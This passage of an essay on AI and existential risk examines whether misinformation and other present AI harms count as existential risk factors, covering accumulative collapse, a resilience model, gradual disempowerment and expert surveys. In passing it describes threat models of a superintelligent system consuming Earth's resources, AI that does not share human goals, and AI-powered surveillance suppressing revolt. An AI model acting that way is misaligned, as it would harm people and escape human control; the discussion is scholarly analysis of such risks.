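Another reason for optimism is that small groups make some of the most important decisions. In October 1962, President John F. Kennedy and his advisers discussed the Soviet missiles in Cuba for almost a week before the public knew about them. In September 1983, a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of incoming American missiles was false. A polarised public would have made little difference to Petrov's judgement, because nobody outside the military knew of the warning.

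Experts can all make the same mistake. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's official list of risks from 2008 to 2020, and Mengesha and colleagues argue that the resulting plans did not anticipate a disease that people could spread without symptoms. Misinformation on social media did not cause that mistake. Small groups of experts also depend on the public to carry out many of their decisions. For example, after a committee approves a vaccine, millions of people still have to turn up for it.

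### AI's benefits

AI may help societies notice dangers and agree on what to do. In a 2024 study, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues found that people's forecasts were roughly a quarter more accurate when they could consult a specially prompted language model than when they used a less capable one. If health officials' forecasts improved as much, officials might order protective equipment before an outbreak.

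Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could help small groups in Britain find common ground while discussing divisive political questions. The model wrote statements intended to win everyone's support, and participants preferred them to human mediators' statements 56% of the time. The groups also became less divided. Chatbots have also reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. But all these participants had agreed to be studied, and people who distrust such a tool may not use it.

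The estimate for pandemics should also include AI's benefits. If AI helped scientists detect outbreaks and develop vaccines faster, it might cut the chance that a severe pandemic becomes a global catastrophe from 10% to 9%. That would lower the total risk by 0.2 percentage points, twice the 0.1 points that AI added by worsening the response. Distrust could reduce this benefit if it led people to refuse the vaccines.

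### From global to existential catastrophe

The 0.1 percentage points in the example are added to the risk of a global catastrophe, so they are not comparable with Ord's figures for existential risk factors. Evidence that distrust spreads disease does little to show whether survivors could rebuild. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that rebuilding would not require them to restore today's institutions or technologies.

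If one in 100 of these global catastrophes led to an unrecoverable collapse, AI would add 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000, to existential risk. But survivors would also need collective capacity to share food, settle disputes and decide what to repair first. Suppose the weakness behind the poor response also raised the chance that a catastrophe would lead to an unrecoverable collapse from 1% to 1.2%, and AI was again responsible for a quarter of the total increase in existential risk. AI would then add about 0.0022 percentage points, more than twice as much, because the same weakness would have made the catastrophe both more likely and harder to recover from.

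## Whether many small harms can add up to an existential catastrophe

In the pandemic example, AI added to the risk by making a separate danger worse. A bolder claim is that enough smaller harms could bring down civilisation by themselves. An engineered virus would threaten even a healthy society, whereas on this claim the smaller harms make society so fragile that a shock it would once have absorbed destroys it for good. This could happen in principle, but nobody has shown that AI is causing it or explained convincingly why the survivors could not rebuild.

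### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024; published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The decisive hypothesis is that the catastrophe comes through an abrupt, large-scale event. Her main example is Bostrom's story of a superintelligent system that is told to make paperclips and uses up everything on Earth, including people. The accumulative hypothesis is that many less severe disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse.

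She uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another, to divide such a collapse into four stages:

1. Perturbation. Something small goes wrong, such as a bug in one AI model.
2. Spread through a network. The fault reaches other systems that depend on the first.
3. Amplification. Those systems make the fault worse, for example by building on false output or by feeding it back to where it started.
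4. Transition at a threshold. The whole system changes abruptly, like a glass that withstands rising pressure and then shatters.

An electricity grid went through all four stages in one afternoon in August 2003. Power lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees, a software fault silenced the operators' alarms, and the failures spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. Most had it back within two days. An abrupt transition is therefore not always permanent, and the accumulative hypothesis depends on a permanent one.

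### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In her story, fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

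An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash the financial markets, people riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The story helps show how harms in different fields could combine, but it is not a forecast, and she gives no probability for it. It is also an awkward illustration of small harms, because mass unemployment and home-made pathogens are very large harms, and a simultaneous attack on three continents' power grids would be a disaster for even a healthy society. A better test of the hypothesis would be a story in which an ordinary bank failure or a bad harvest destroys a society weakened only by scandals and false stories.

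### A single event or a slow decline

Kasirzadeh contrasts her hypothesis with Ord's view that an existential catastrophe is "a single decisive event" and not a combination of events that is bad in total. Taken literally, Ord's view seems to exclude an accumulation of harms by definition.

A slow decline can include a decisive event that nobody notices. Suppose a rower is drifting towards a waterfall in a current that gradually strengthens. At some point she can no longer row hard enough to get back, but nothing visible happens there, and she may not go over the edge for another ten minutes. Ord could say that the catastrophe happened when she passed that point, and Kasirzadeh could say, without contradicting him, that the long drift caused it.

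*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which people who let AI do their exploring for them gradually lose the ability to adapt. A person who starts above a certain threshold can keep a high level of that ability, but anyone who falls below the threshold continues to lose it until none is left.

The idea of a slow catastrophe also predates this dispute. Bostrom's 2002 article described a "whimper", in which evolution gradually erodes humanity's potential or core values. Ord himself describes climate change as a gradual, continuous process and still discusses it as an existential risk.

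Some of the disagreement is therefore about definitions. Greaves examines a definition based on how far an event lowers the expected value of the future. Suppose 100 setbacks each destroy 1% of the remaining value. Together they destroy 63% of the original value, but no single setback looks like an existential catastrophe. Whether an existential catastrophe has occurred depends on whether the 100 setbacks count as a single event.

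People who agree on how to define a catastrophe can still disagree about what caused the collapse in the 2040 story. The answer depends on what would have happened if somebody had prevented the cyberattack. The accumulated damage was the main cause if the next drought or bank failure would have brought the society down a year later, whereas the attack was the main cause if the society would have lasted another century, though nobody can test which is true.

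### Harm and repair

Kasirzadeh compares accumulating AI harms with greenhouse gases and nuclear weapons, which also build up gradually. But much of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the air for centuries, and a warhead exists until somebody dismantles it. A society can repair damage to its courts or news media, so such damage builds up only if it happens faster than the repairs.

Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience. New harms cost it 5 points a year, and each year it repairs a tenth of its total shortfall. The rule is:

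next year's shortfall = this year's shortfall + new harm − (repair rate × this year's shortfall)

The shortfall stops growing when each year's repairs equal that year's new harm. This happens when the shortfall equals the yearly harm divided by the repair rate, which for this society is 5 ÷ 0.1, or 50 points. A second society that suffers the same harm but repairs a quarter of its shortfall each year settles at a shortfall of 20 points.

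| Years of harm | Shortfall if society repairs a tenth | Shortfall if society repairs a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 15 |
| 10 | 33 | 19 |
| 20 | 44 | 20 |
| Long run | 50 | 20 |

If a shock costing 60 points comes in the long run, it overwhelms the first society, which has only 50 left, but the second has 80 and survives. If the same shock comes after five years, both societies survive. The rate of repair matters as much as the amount of harm, because doubling the rate lowers the long-run shortfall as much as halving the harm.

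In this model, a steady flow of harm never makes either society collapse without a shock, because the decline levels off. The decline continues only if harm keeps growing or repair weakens. Kasirzadeh expects repair to weaken, because she thinks a society becomes less able to correct itself as disruptions accumulate. That is plausible for misinformation and election interference, since accurate news and fair elections help a society correct its mistakes.

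The outcome can be much worse if a society's ability to repair harm weakens as it loses resilience. Suppose the second society's repair rate falls in step with its resilience, from a quarter at full resilience to an eighth at half. Its shortfall then settles at about 28 instead of 20. A shock of 40 raises the shortfall to 68, and the society slowly recovers. A shock of 50 raises it to 78, where each year's new harm exceeds what the society can repair, so its resilience falls to zero even without another shock. If the yearly harm rose from 5 to more than 6.25, repairs could never keep up, and the society would collapse without any shock.

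These numbers are invented, and a real society's resilience isn't a single number. But they show that the hypothesis is coherent and that a modest increase in harm could matter a great deal to a society already near its limit.

AI can also speed up repair. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how AI could help detect cyberattacks, find treatments faster and strengthen public administration. The report adds that measures to build resilience in different fields can reinforce one another. If AI raised the first society's yearly harm from 5 to 6 but its repair rate from 10% to 15%, the long-run shortfall would fall from 50 to 40. Nobody has measured either effect for a real country, so we don't know whether AI is currently making societies more or less fragile.

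### Whether societies would adapt

People tend to react when something harms them. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh's scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse, and that people in it look on without real opposition as disaster approaches. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI use.

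This objection slightly overstates what Kasirzadeh leaves out. Her diagram of the decline zigzags to allow for local recoveries, and in her account citizens resist surveillance, although governments respond with more of it. But she doesn't explain why harmful reactions would outweigh helpful ones, so the objection still has force.

Resistance does not always repair the harm, either. The Luddites lost after the British government sent soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Jedlička himself expects that AI may divide societies into people who depend on it for their living and people it has harmed, and that the two groups may fight. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society caused by people's expectation of extremely advanced AI, whether or not it ever arrives. His criticism is a reason to think a smooth decline into catastrophe is less likely,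 but it adds social conflict as another way for things to go wrong.

A society also needs some warning before it can adapt. In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh compares accumulative risk with a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so small failures didn't lead to stricter rules, and the system looked robust until it reached a tipping point. If a society's institutions make up for one another's failures, its fragility might go unnoticed in the same way.

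She also explains why cautious officials might never act. Suppose that 1,000 separate decisions to use AI each add one chance in 100,000 of a catastrophe. An official who considers any one of them will see a real benefit and a negligible risk, and will approve it. Together, the decisions add almost a 1% chance of catastrophe, yet no official has made an obvious mistake, because each judged only one decision.

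A related argument against existential risk from AI is that humanity will have several separate opportunities to prevent a disaster. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) concludes that this argument raises essential considerations but is not a compelling reason to give the risk less attention. Such opportunities help only if people recognise them. After the financial crisis, central banks came to rely on stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a sudden shock, instead of waiting for banks to fail, but there is no equivalent test for a whole society.

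### Whether failures would coincide

A worldwide collapse would require many countries to fail at about the same time. Jedlička doubts that AI will affect them all alike. The European Union regulates AI strictly and has strong protection for workers, the Chinese state controls companies and public debate, and the United States has relied mainly on voluntary measures. A harm that builds up in one of these places may not do so in the others.

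Suppose the world has ten regions, and each has a 10% chance of collapsing in a given decade. If the collapses are independent, the chance that all ten happen in the same decade is one in ten billion. But if there is also a 1% chance of an event that would collapse all ten regions together, the chance of a worldwide collapse is about 1%, and nearly all of that risk comes from the shared cause.

AI could cause many institutions to fail at once if governments, banks and hospitals everywhere depended on the same few models. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals in many countries. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which small failures in complex and tightly connected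 systems can combine into a catastrophe even when each part seems to work as intended.

But when many systems fail at once, most of them can also recover soon afterwards. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 90 minutes, and nearly all of the affected computers were working again within about a week. Grey and Segerie give the example of the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another and American shares lost about a trillion dollars in value in minutes. A five-second automatic pause in futures trading helped stop the fall, and most prices had recovered within half an hour.

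Grey and Segerie classify such crashes as decisive risks because they are sudden and have a clear trigger. In their terms, the last stage of Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario would be a decisive failure. Whether the slow build-up made the sudden failure possible matters more than the label, and Grey and Segerie do not deny that a build-up could do this.

### Collapse and recovery in history

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without causing extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. The historical record partly supports both sides.

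There is some historical evidence that societies can slowly become fragile. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued that societies solve problems by adding officials, armies and rules, and that each addition brings a smaller benefit than the last, until a shock the society could once have handled brings it down. Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2023) studied how long hundreds of premodern states lasted. The risk that a state would end rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off, as one would expect if states gradually lost resilience. But a state can end because a neighbour conquers it, and most of its people may carry on much as before.

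There is also evidence that setbacks can make societies stronger. Philip Riris and colleagues (2024) studied archaeological data covering 30,000 years and found that prehistoric populations that suffered more frequent downturns became better at withstanding and recovering from later ones. If modern societies learn in the same way, a series of moderate AI scandals could leave them better prepared. However, people can learn only from damage they notice, and a gradual loss of reliable information is harder to recognise than a famine.

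Past collapses were serious but not permanent. After the palaces of Mycenaean Greece fell around 1200 BC, Greeks apparently stopped writing for about four centuries. The Maya abandoned many of their large southern cities in the ninth and tenth centuries, but millions of people speak Mayan languages today.

Kasirzadeh replies that earlier civilisations were far less connected than today's world, where a disease that began in one region disrupted economies and daily life everywhere within months. This is a good reason to expect a modern collapse to spread further, but it does not show that the collapse would be permanent. Wider spread could also make recovery harder, because neighbours often help a society recover. The Greeks, for example, began writing again with an alphabet they adapted from the Phoenicians. After a worldwide collapse, there might be no unaffected neighbour to learn from.

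Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse, adds in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that modern people would find it harder to fall back on farming or foraging, and that weapons are now much deadlier. But survivors would have books, tools and scrap metal that the Greeks of 1200 BC did not. They would also live in many different places, some of which would probably be less badly affected than others.

Risk estimates depend heavily on whether they include temporary collapses. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees put the chance of a civilisational collapse at one in two, while Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe at one in six. According to the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, Ord explained that Rees meant any collapse, whereas he counts only those from which civilisation can't recover.

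*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets out five steps that a complete argument would need: an AI-related hazard has serious real-world effects, the effects spread widely, attempts to intervene fail, the result is a catastrophe for civilisation as a whole, and efforts to preserve or rebuild fail too. If each step had a 50% chance, given the steps before it, the whole sequence would have a probability of about 3%. Other sequences could lead to the same end, so this would not be the total risk, but a story can be believable at every step and still be unlikely as a whole. The 2040 story describes the first four steps in detail but covers the fifth only by stating that recovery would be extremely hard and irreversible collapse possible.

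### Unknown thresholds and the problem of testing

Kasirzadeh refers to "critical thresholds" but leaves identifying them to later work. She suggests using risk assessment, historical precedents, expert opinion and regular monitoring. Until they are identified, nobody can tell whether a country resembles the society with a shortfall of 20 or the one with a shortfall of 50.

It may be possible to learn something about a society's resilience indirectly, from how quickly it recovers from small shocks. In the simple version of the repair model, a society that repairs a tenth of its shortfall each year takes nearly seven years to undo half the damage from a small extra shock, while one that repairs a quarter takes about two and a half. When damage also weakens repair, recovery keeps slowing as the yearly harm approaches the level that causes collapse. Ecologists have looked for the same slowing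 in lakes and other natural systems that may be near a tipping point.

Researchers could measure how long governments take to correct a wrongful benefits policy or restore services after a cyberattack, and whether that time is getting longer. Comparing response times would be difficult because no two shocks are alike and countries suffer few large ones. A government might also correct mistakes quickly in one field and slowly in another.

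Critics can fairly complain that the hypothesis is hard to refute. A believer can say that a society that seems healthy is accumulating hidden damage, or that one that collapsed after a war had been weakened by earlier harms. Kasirzadeh answers a similar objection, that the model is too complex and unpredictable to be useful, by arguing that its complexity makes it more realistic. This explains why the hypothesis might be true, but not what evidence would show that it was false.

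She proposes computer simulations as a next step. These could show which assumptions lead to collapse, but not whether those assumptions are correct. The small repair model already produces either survival or ruin, depending on the numbers chosen.

Supporters of the hypothesis could make it testable by predicting, for example, that countries where AI has caused more harm will take longer to recover from unrelated shocks, or that a failure in one field will increasingly cause failures in others. If recovery times stayed the same or got shorter while such harms increased, that would count against the hypothesis. Kasirzadeh says there is no inherent reason to consider the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, but even if that is right, both could be very unlikely.

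### Gradual disempowerment

People often discuss the accumulative hypothesis together with a different idea, gradual disempowerment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI did this work better and more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to do what people want. This could happen without any AI system seizing power or any single leap in ability.

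They compare this with countries that live on oil revenue. A government that doesn't need taxes from its citizens has less reason to listen to them. Suppose that workers provide 80% of a government's income and a tenth of them refuse to pay tax. The government loses 8% of its income and will probably negotiate. If AI companies provide 90% of the income and workers only 10%, the same protest costs the government 1% of its income.

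Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one institution would protect people from another. A state could tax AI companies and give everyone an income, but people would then rely on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation.

On the accumulative hypothesis, institutions break down and a shock destroys them, whereas in gradual disempowerment they may work better than ever, with less crime and a growing economy, while people lose the ability to influence them. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a worse version in which people can no longer afford basic necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Rebuilding the power grid or the courts would not solve either version of disempowerment.

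Misinformation, election interference and discrimination are also less central to gradual disempowerment. A country with accurate news, honest elections and fair officials could still lose control in this way if its voters no longer mattered economically. Fair elections would help, because voters could pass laws that kept people in important jobs. But companies and countries that kept people in those jobs might fall behind those that didn't.

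The idea is mostly a prediction. Kulveit and colleagues note that pay for human work has stayed at around 60% of the American economy for over a century, so the change they fear had not appeared in that figure when they wrote. Jedlička also objects to this scenario, because he expects people to revolt and countries to follow different paths. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that AI-powered police and surveillance might stop a revolt before it began.

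Handing work to AI does not by itself permanently disempower people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people may keep the right to make decisions and the means to replace the systems they use. A parliament that lets AI assess taxes can take the job back as long as somebody still knows how to do it and nobody who profits from the AI system can block the change.

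## Arguments for and against counting these harms as existential risk factors

Misinformation, election interference and discrimination can count as existential risk factors even if they could not bring down civilisation by themselves, because a risk factor only has to make some other catastrophe more likely. They probably do so to some degree, but people disagree about whether the effect is large enough to justify the label and whether the label does more good than harm. Laws and company policies mostly avoid the word "existential" and treat these harms as systemic risks, manipulation or violations of rights.

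### What would justify the label

Misinformation could raise existential risk by too little to count as an existential risk factor. Even if it raises the risk enough to count, calling it a risk factor might not help anyone decide what to do. For comparison, bad coffee in the control room of a nuclear power station probably raises the chance of an accident slightly, since operators who dislike it may drink less and be less alert, but nobody would mention such a tiny effect in a safety report. Tiredness has a much larger effect and belongs in the report, but mentioning it helps only if managers can act on it, for example by shortening shifts.

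"Enough" can mean several things. One test is the factor's total contribution, which Ord measures by asking how far existential risk would fall if the factor were at its minimum. Another is the effect of a small change, such as AI making misinformation slightly worse. A third is how much risk people could remove for a given amount of money or work. The invented figures below, which give falls in risk in percentage points, show that these tests can rank factors differently.

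| Factor | Fall in risk if it disappeared | Fall if it shrank by a tenth | Cost of shrinking it by a tenth | Fall per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility between great powers | 1.5 | 0.05 | $50 billion | 0.001 |
| Misinformation | 0.5 | 0.10 | $20 billion | 0.005 |
| Slow detection of outbreaks | 0.1 | 0.02 | $1 billion | 0.02 |

Hostility contributes the most risk in total, but reducing it slightly helps little because the rivals keep their weapons. A small change in misinformation has the largest effect, as could happen if vaccination rates were close to the level below which outbreaks grow. Detecting outbreaks faster removes the most risk per dollar, although its total contribution is the smallest.

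Explaining where the danger comes from requires an estimate of the total risk that a factor contributes. A government deciding how much to worry about a new video generator needs to know the effect of a small change in the factor, and a donor needs to know how much each dollar would reduce the risk. People often use the total to argue for funding, which is a mistake because a large factor may be very expensive to reduce.

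There is no agreed minimum size for an existential risk factor. Many people already accept climate change as one, so Ord's guess that it adds between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to existential risk is a reasonable standard for the combined effect of these harms.

### The case for counting them

Weaker institutions could make many dangers slightly worse at once. If they raised every risk in Ord's total of one in six by a relative 1%, the total would rise by about 0.17 percentage points, which is more than the low end of his guess for climate change.

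However, 0.1 of those 0.17 points come from AI that does not share human goals, because Ord puts that danger at one in ten. Someone who puts it at one in 1,000 but agrees with him about everything else would get a rise of about 0.07 points, which falls short of the standard. Whether these harms count as existential risk factors may therefore depend on how dangerous one thinks misaligned AI is. The rise of a hundredth is also an invented figure, and nobody has measured the real one.

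It therefore matters especially whether these harms weaken the institutions that have to govern AI. That is plausible, but at least one prominent AI safety bill failed for reasons other than misinformation. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, he was concerned that the bill could burden the state's AI companies and that it overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised models.

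Newsom signed a narrower law on advanced AI models in 2025, so one failure did not prevent later legislation. But one party dominates California's politics, so agreement there is weak evidence that legislators elsewhere can agree.

Supporters also point out that these harms already exist and need no forecasting. An agency can change how it checks benefit claims and find out within a year whether it accuses fewer innocent people, while nobody can test a defence against superintelligent AI this way. Repairing institutions now would also leave them in better condition if a greater danger appeared later.

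The fact that these harms already exist is a good reason to work on them, but it is weak evidence of how much they add to existential risk, since some existing harms, such as traffic noise, add little or nothing to it. Similarly, a trial showing that a remedy reduces false accusations does not show that it reduces the chance of extinction.

### Objections about size

The label "existential risk factor" may cover too much, as Ord warned. Corruption, poor schools, bad housing and loneliness all make it harder for people to cooperate, so they probably add something to existential risk. If the label covers all of them, it doesn't help anyone choose among them.

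*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* finds a similar weakness in what it calls the Argument from Human Frailty. According to this argument, AI can cause extinction only in combination with human failings such as carelessness, selfishness and poor judgement, so there is little need for separate work on an AI takeover. But if every technological disaster traces back to some human failing, advice to reduce human failings is correct but too general to act on, and so is advice to reduce whatever weakens society.

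Supporters can reply that a sensible standard would exclude most things. Thousands of habits slightly affect the risk of heart disease, yet doctors single out smoking and high blood pressure because these have large effects. People could likewise reserve the term "existential risk factor" for conditions whose effect on existential risk exceeds a stated size. That effect would be hard to measure, because nobody has a record of extinctions comparable to the records doctors have from millions of patients.

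One objection is that no study connects a fake video or a biased hiring tool to human extinction, and it is hard to imagine one that could. Supporters can answer that nobody has measured the effect of great-power war on extinction either, and that an effect can exist without being measured. This is correct, but war has a shorter route to extinction. Nuclear weapons exist, and a war would give governments a reason to use them. Misinformation would have to change what people do, weaken a response that matters, and do so during a disaster severe enough to threaten humanity's future, so it is reasonable to be much less confident about its effect.

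Even if these harms add a good deal to existential risk, other work may reduce that risk at a lower cost. Many governments, newspapers and technology companies already work on misinformation, so an extra dollar may achieve less there than in a neglected field. Supporters can reply that honest elections and fair benefit decisions are worth paying for anyway. A city replacing its benefits software, for example, could choose a design that also keeps residents willing to cooperate in an emergency, at little extra cost. Election officials also can't easily switch to virology. These replies support small changes to work that people would do anyway, but not moving money from outbreak detection to fact-checking.

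### Censorship and emergency powers

Another objection is that calling political disputes existential could justify oppressive measures. With about eight billion people alive, raising the chance of extinction by one in a billion is, on a simple calculation, as bad as causing eight deaths. An official who reasoned this way could defend imprisoning someone for a false post, and that person couldn't refute the charge because nobody can check such a small probability.

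Governments have restricted speech during emergencies much less serious than a threat to humanity's survival. In March 2020, Hungary's parliament allowed the government to rule by decree with no fixed end date and set prison sentences of up to five years for spreading falsehoods that hindered the response to Covid. Greater restrictions might seem justified in an emergency that people describe as existential.

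Existential language can also damage elections. In 2016 the conservative writer Michael Anton compared the US presidential election to Flight 93, the plane whose passengers fought their hijackers on 11 September 2001, and told conservatives to charge the cockpit or die. Many Democrats have since called Donald Trump an existential threat to democracy. A voter who takes such language literally may conclude that cheating is better than losing, so it could encourage election interference, one of the harms that people use it to oppose.

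Supporters can fairly reply that the label doesn't require any particular remedy, and that censorship is usually a bad one by their own standard. A society needs to correct its mistakes, and officials who can punish falsehood may punish the people who notice those mistakes. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for spreading false rumours after he warned colleagues about a disease that resembled SARS. Someone who wants to protect collective capacity should therefore prefer remedies that don't let officials decide what is true, such as disclosing who paid for an advertisement or giving people a quick appeal against an automated decision.

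The reply shows that calling misinformation a risk factor does not require censoring it, but a government looking for an excuse to take emergency powers could still use the label. People who use the label could reduce this danger by stating how small and uncertain the estimated effect of misinformation is, though politicians may leave out that qualification in their speeches.

### Whether talk of existential risk distracts from present harms

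Some critics think that discussing extinction distracts from the harms AI does now. A 2023 *Nature* editorial made this case, urging readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that governments have to regulate both kinds of danger, and that a coordinated approach would reduce the risk of inefficient specialisation.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on individuals in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing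 would not affect the results.

The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing such a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third experiments. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference small enough to be chance. Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

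This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that more concern about one danger leaves less for another. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding and expertise. A few headlines also can't show the effect of years of coverage. And Hoes and Gilardi compared extinction with immediate harms as separate subjects, so they didn't test what happens when people hear that misinformation is itself a risk factor for extinction.

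*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* evaluates critics' claims about how talk of existential risk affects institutions: that it increases investment in AI, gives technology executives too much influence over policy, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to neglect the present. It considers whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from current harms. It finds the claims largely unsupported. For example, ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment, and tobacco and energy executives influenced policy without any talk of extinction.

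The paper accepts that there may be trade-offs. People concerned about bias might spend money cleaning training data, which may do little to prevent a takeover by AI. One of the paper's seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so critics may want evidence from a more neutral source.

Companies' public statements also don't fit the claim that they hide present harms behind future ones. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, examined documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination as a risk and only 15% acknowledged misalignment. But the sample excluded several leading developers because they are not publicly listed, and a company can mention discrimination in a report without doing much about it.

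### Whether existential framing misleads

Other critics object to the framing even if it doesn't distract anyone. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compare arguments about extinction with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible punishment for disbelief is infinite. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite loss, gives an infinite expected loss. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, even an absurdly unlikely route to it outweighs poverty or war.

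The criticism also applies to risk factors. If extinction were infinitely bad, misinformation and a minor distraction in a control room would both have infinite expected harm, and there would be no way to decide which deserved more attention. Ord's measure avoids this problem because it compares finite changes in probability. But treating even the smallest of those changes as decisive because so much is at stake is a version of the same mistake.

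Richards and colleagues, one of whom is a vice president at Google, also think the framing is unnecessary. They say that AI systems capable of manipulation could lead to breakdowns in society and democracy, and that these "may not be existential, but they are certainly bad enough". They suggest that work on present problems would also help prevent longer-term dangers. They therefore agree with much of the case for risk factors and mainly object to its emphasis. They may be right that the emphasis is unhelpful for people who already want to stop disinformation, but it could still be useful to someone who cares mostly about extinction and has never thought about elections.

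*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) goes further and dismisses the discussion of existential risk as "speculative ideology". It argues that job losses, bias and the concentration of computing power had happened, while the events an existential catastrophe would require, including AI systems repeatedly improving themselves, had not. This judgement was about AI in 2025, and the field changes quickly. The argument also concerns superintelligence, so it does not count against the routes to catastrophe through pandemics and nuclear crises.

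### How experts rank the harms

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, conducted in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts saw one another's anonymous reasons and could revise their answers. Each rated the severity of only the risks they knew about. On average, they gave a 12.8% chance (95% interval 8.9% to 18.1%) that false or misleading information from AI would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies took no new measures. They ranked this risk fifth of 24 for expected severity. They gave the highest chance of catastrophe, 21.5%, to dangerous AI capabilities such as designing weapons.

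When all the experts were asked to name the three risks that worried them most, 22.1% chose disinformation and influence, and 21.6% chose the loss of a shared sense of reality. Only weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) and the concentration of power (23.5%) were chosen more often.

These figures estimate catastrophic risk, not existential risk. The survey counted a harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to society. One expert supported a high estimate by citing the cost of scams and the tariffs that a false post about trade might provoke. Either could cost $100 billion without threatening humanity's survival.

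The survey's scale of severity fits the idea of a risk factor quite well. The survey classed election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns and systemic discrimination as "minor" harms, systematic voter suppression as "substantial", and a global collapse of democracy or oppression on a global scale as "catastrophic". On this scale, the lesser harms matter most for what they could lead to. However, the label "minor" may understate the harm to individuals, such as wrongly accused parents.

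Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than skilled forecasters do. Participants in forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, although at least one tournament defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths. The survey also had no question about how easily each risk could be reduced, so it can't show where a donor's money would do the most good.

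*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed a smaller panel about the dangers to democratic societies in particular. The panel consisted of 29 European policymakers, researchers and other experts, surveyed in mid-2024. In the first round, 55% were especially concerned about the concentration of power, 46% about disinformation and 41% about algorithmic discrimination. Only 22 people took part in that round, so the figures for disinformation and discrimination differ by one person.

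Several members of the panel were more concerned about near- and medium-term risks than existential ones. One thought that talk of AI safety oversimplifies the problem but also gives countries a framework for cooperation. If so, describing these harms as severe risks may help diplomats even when it adds nothing to a scientific account of them.

### Systemic risk in European law

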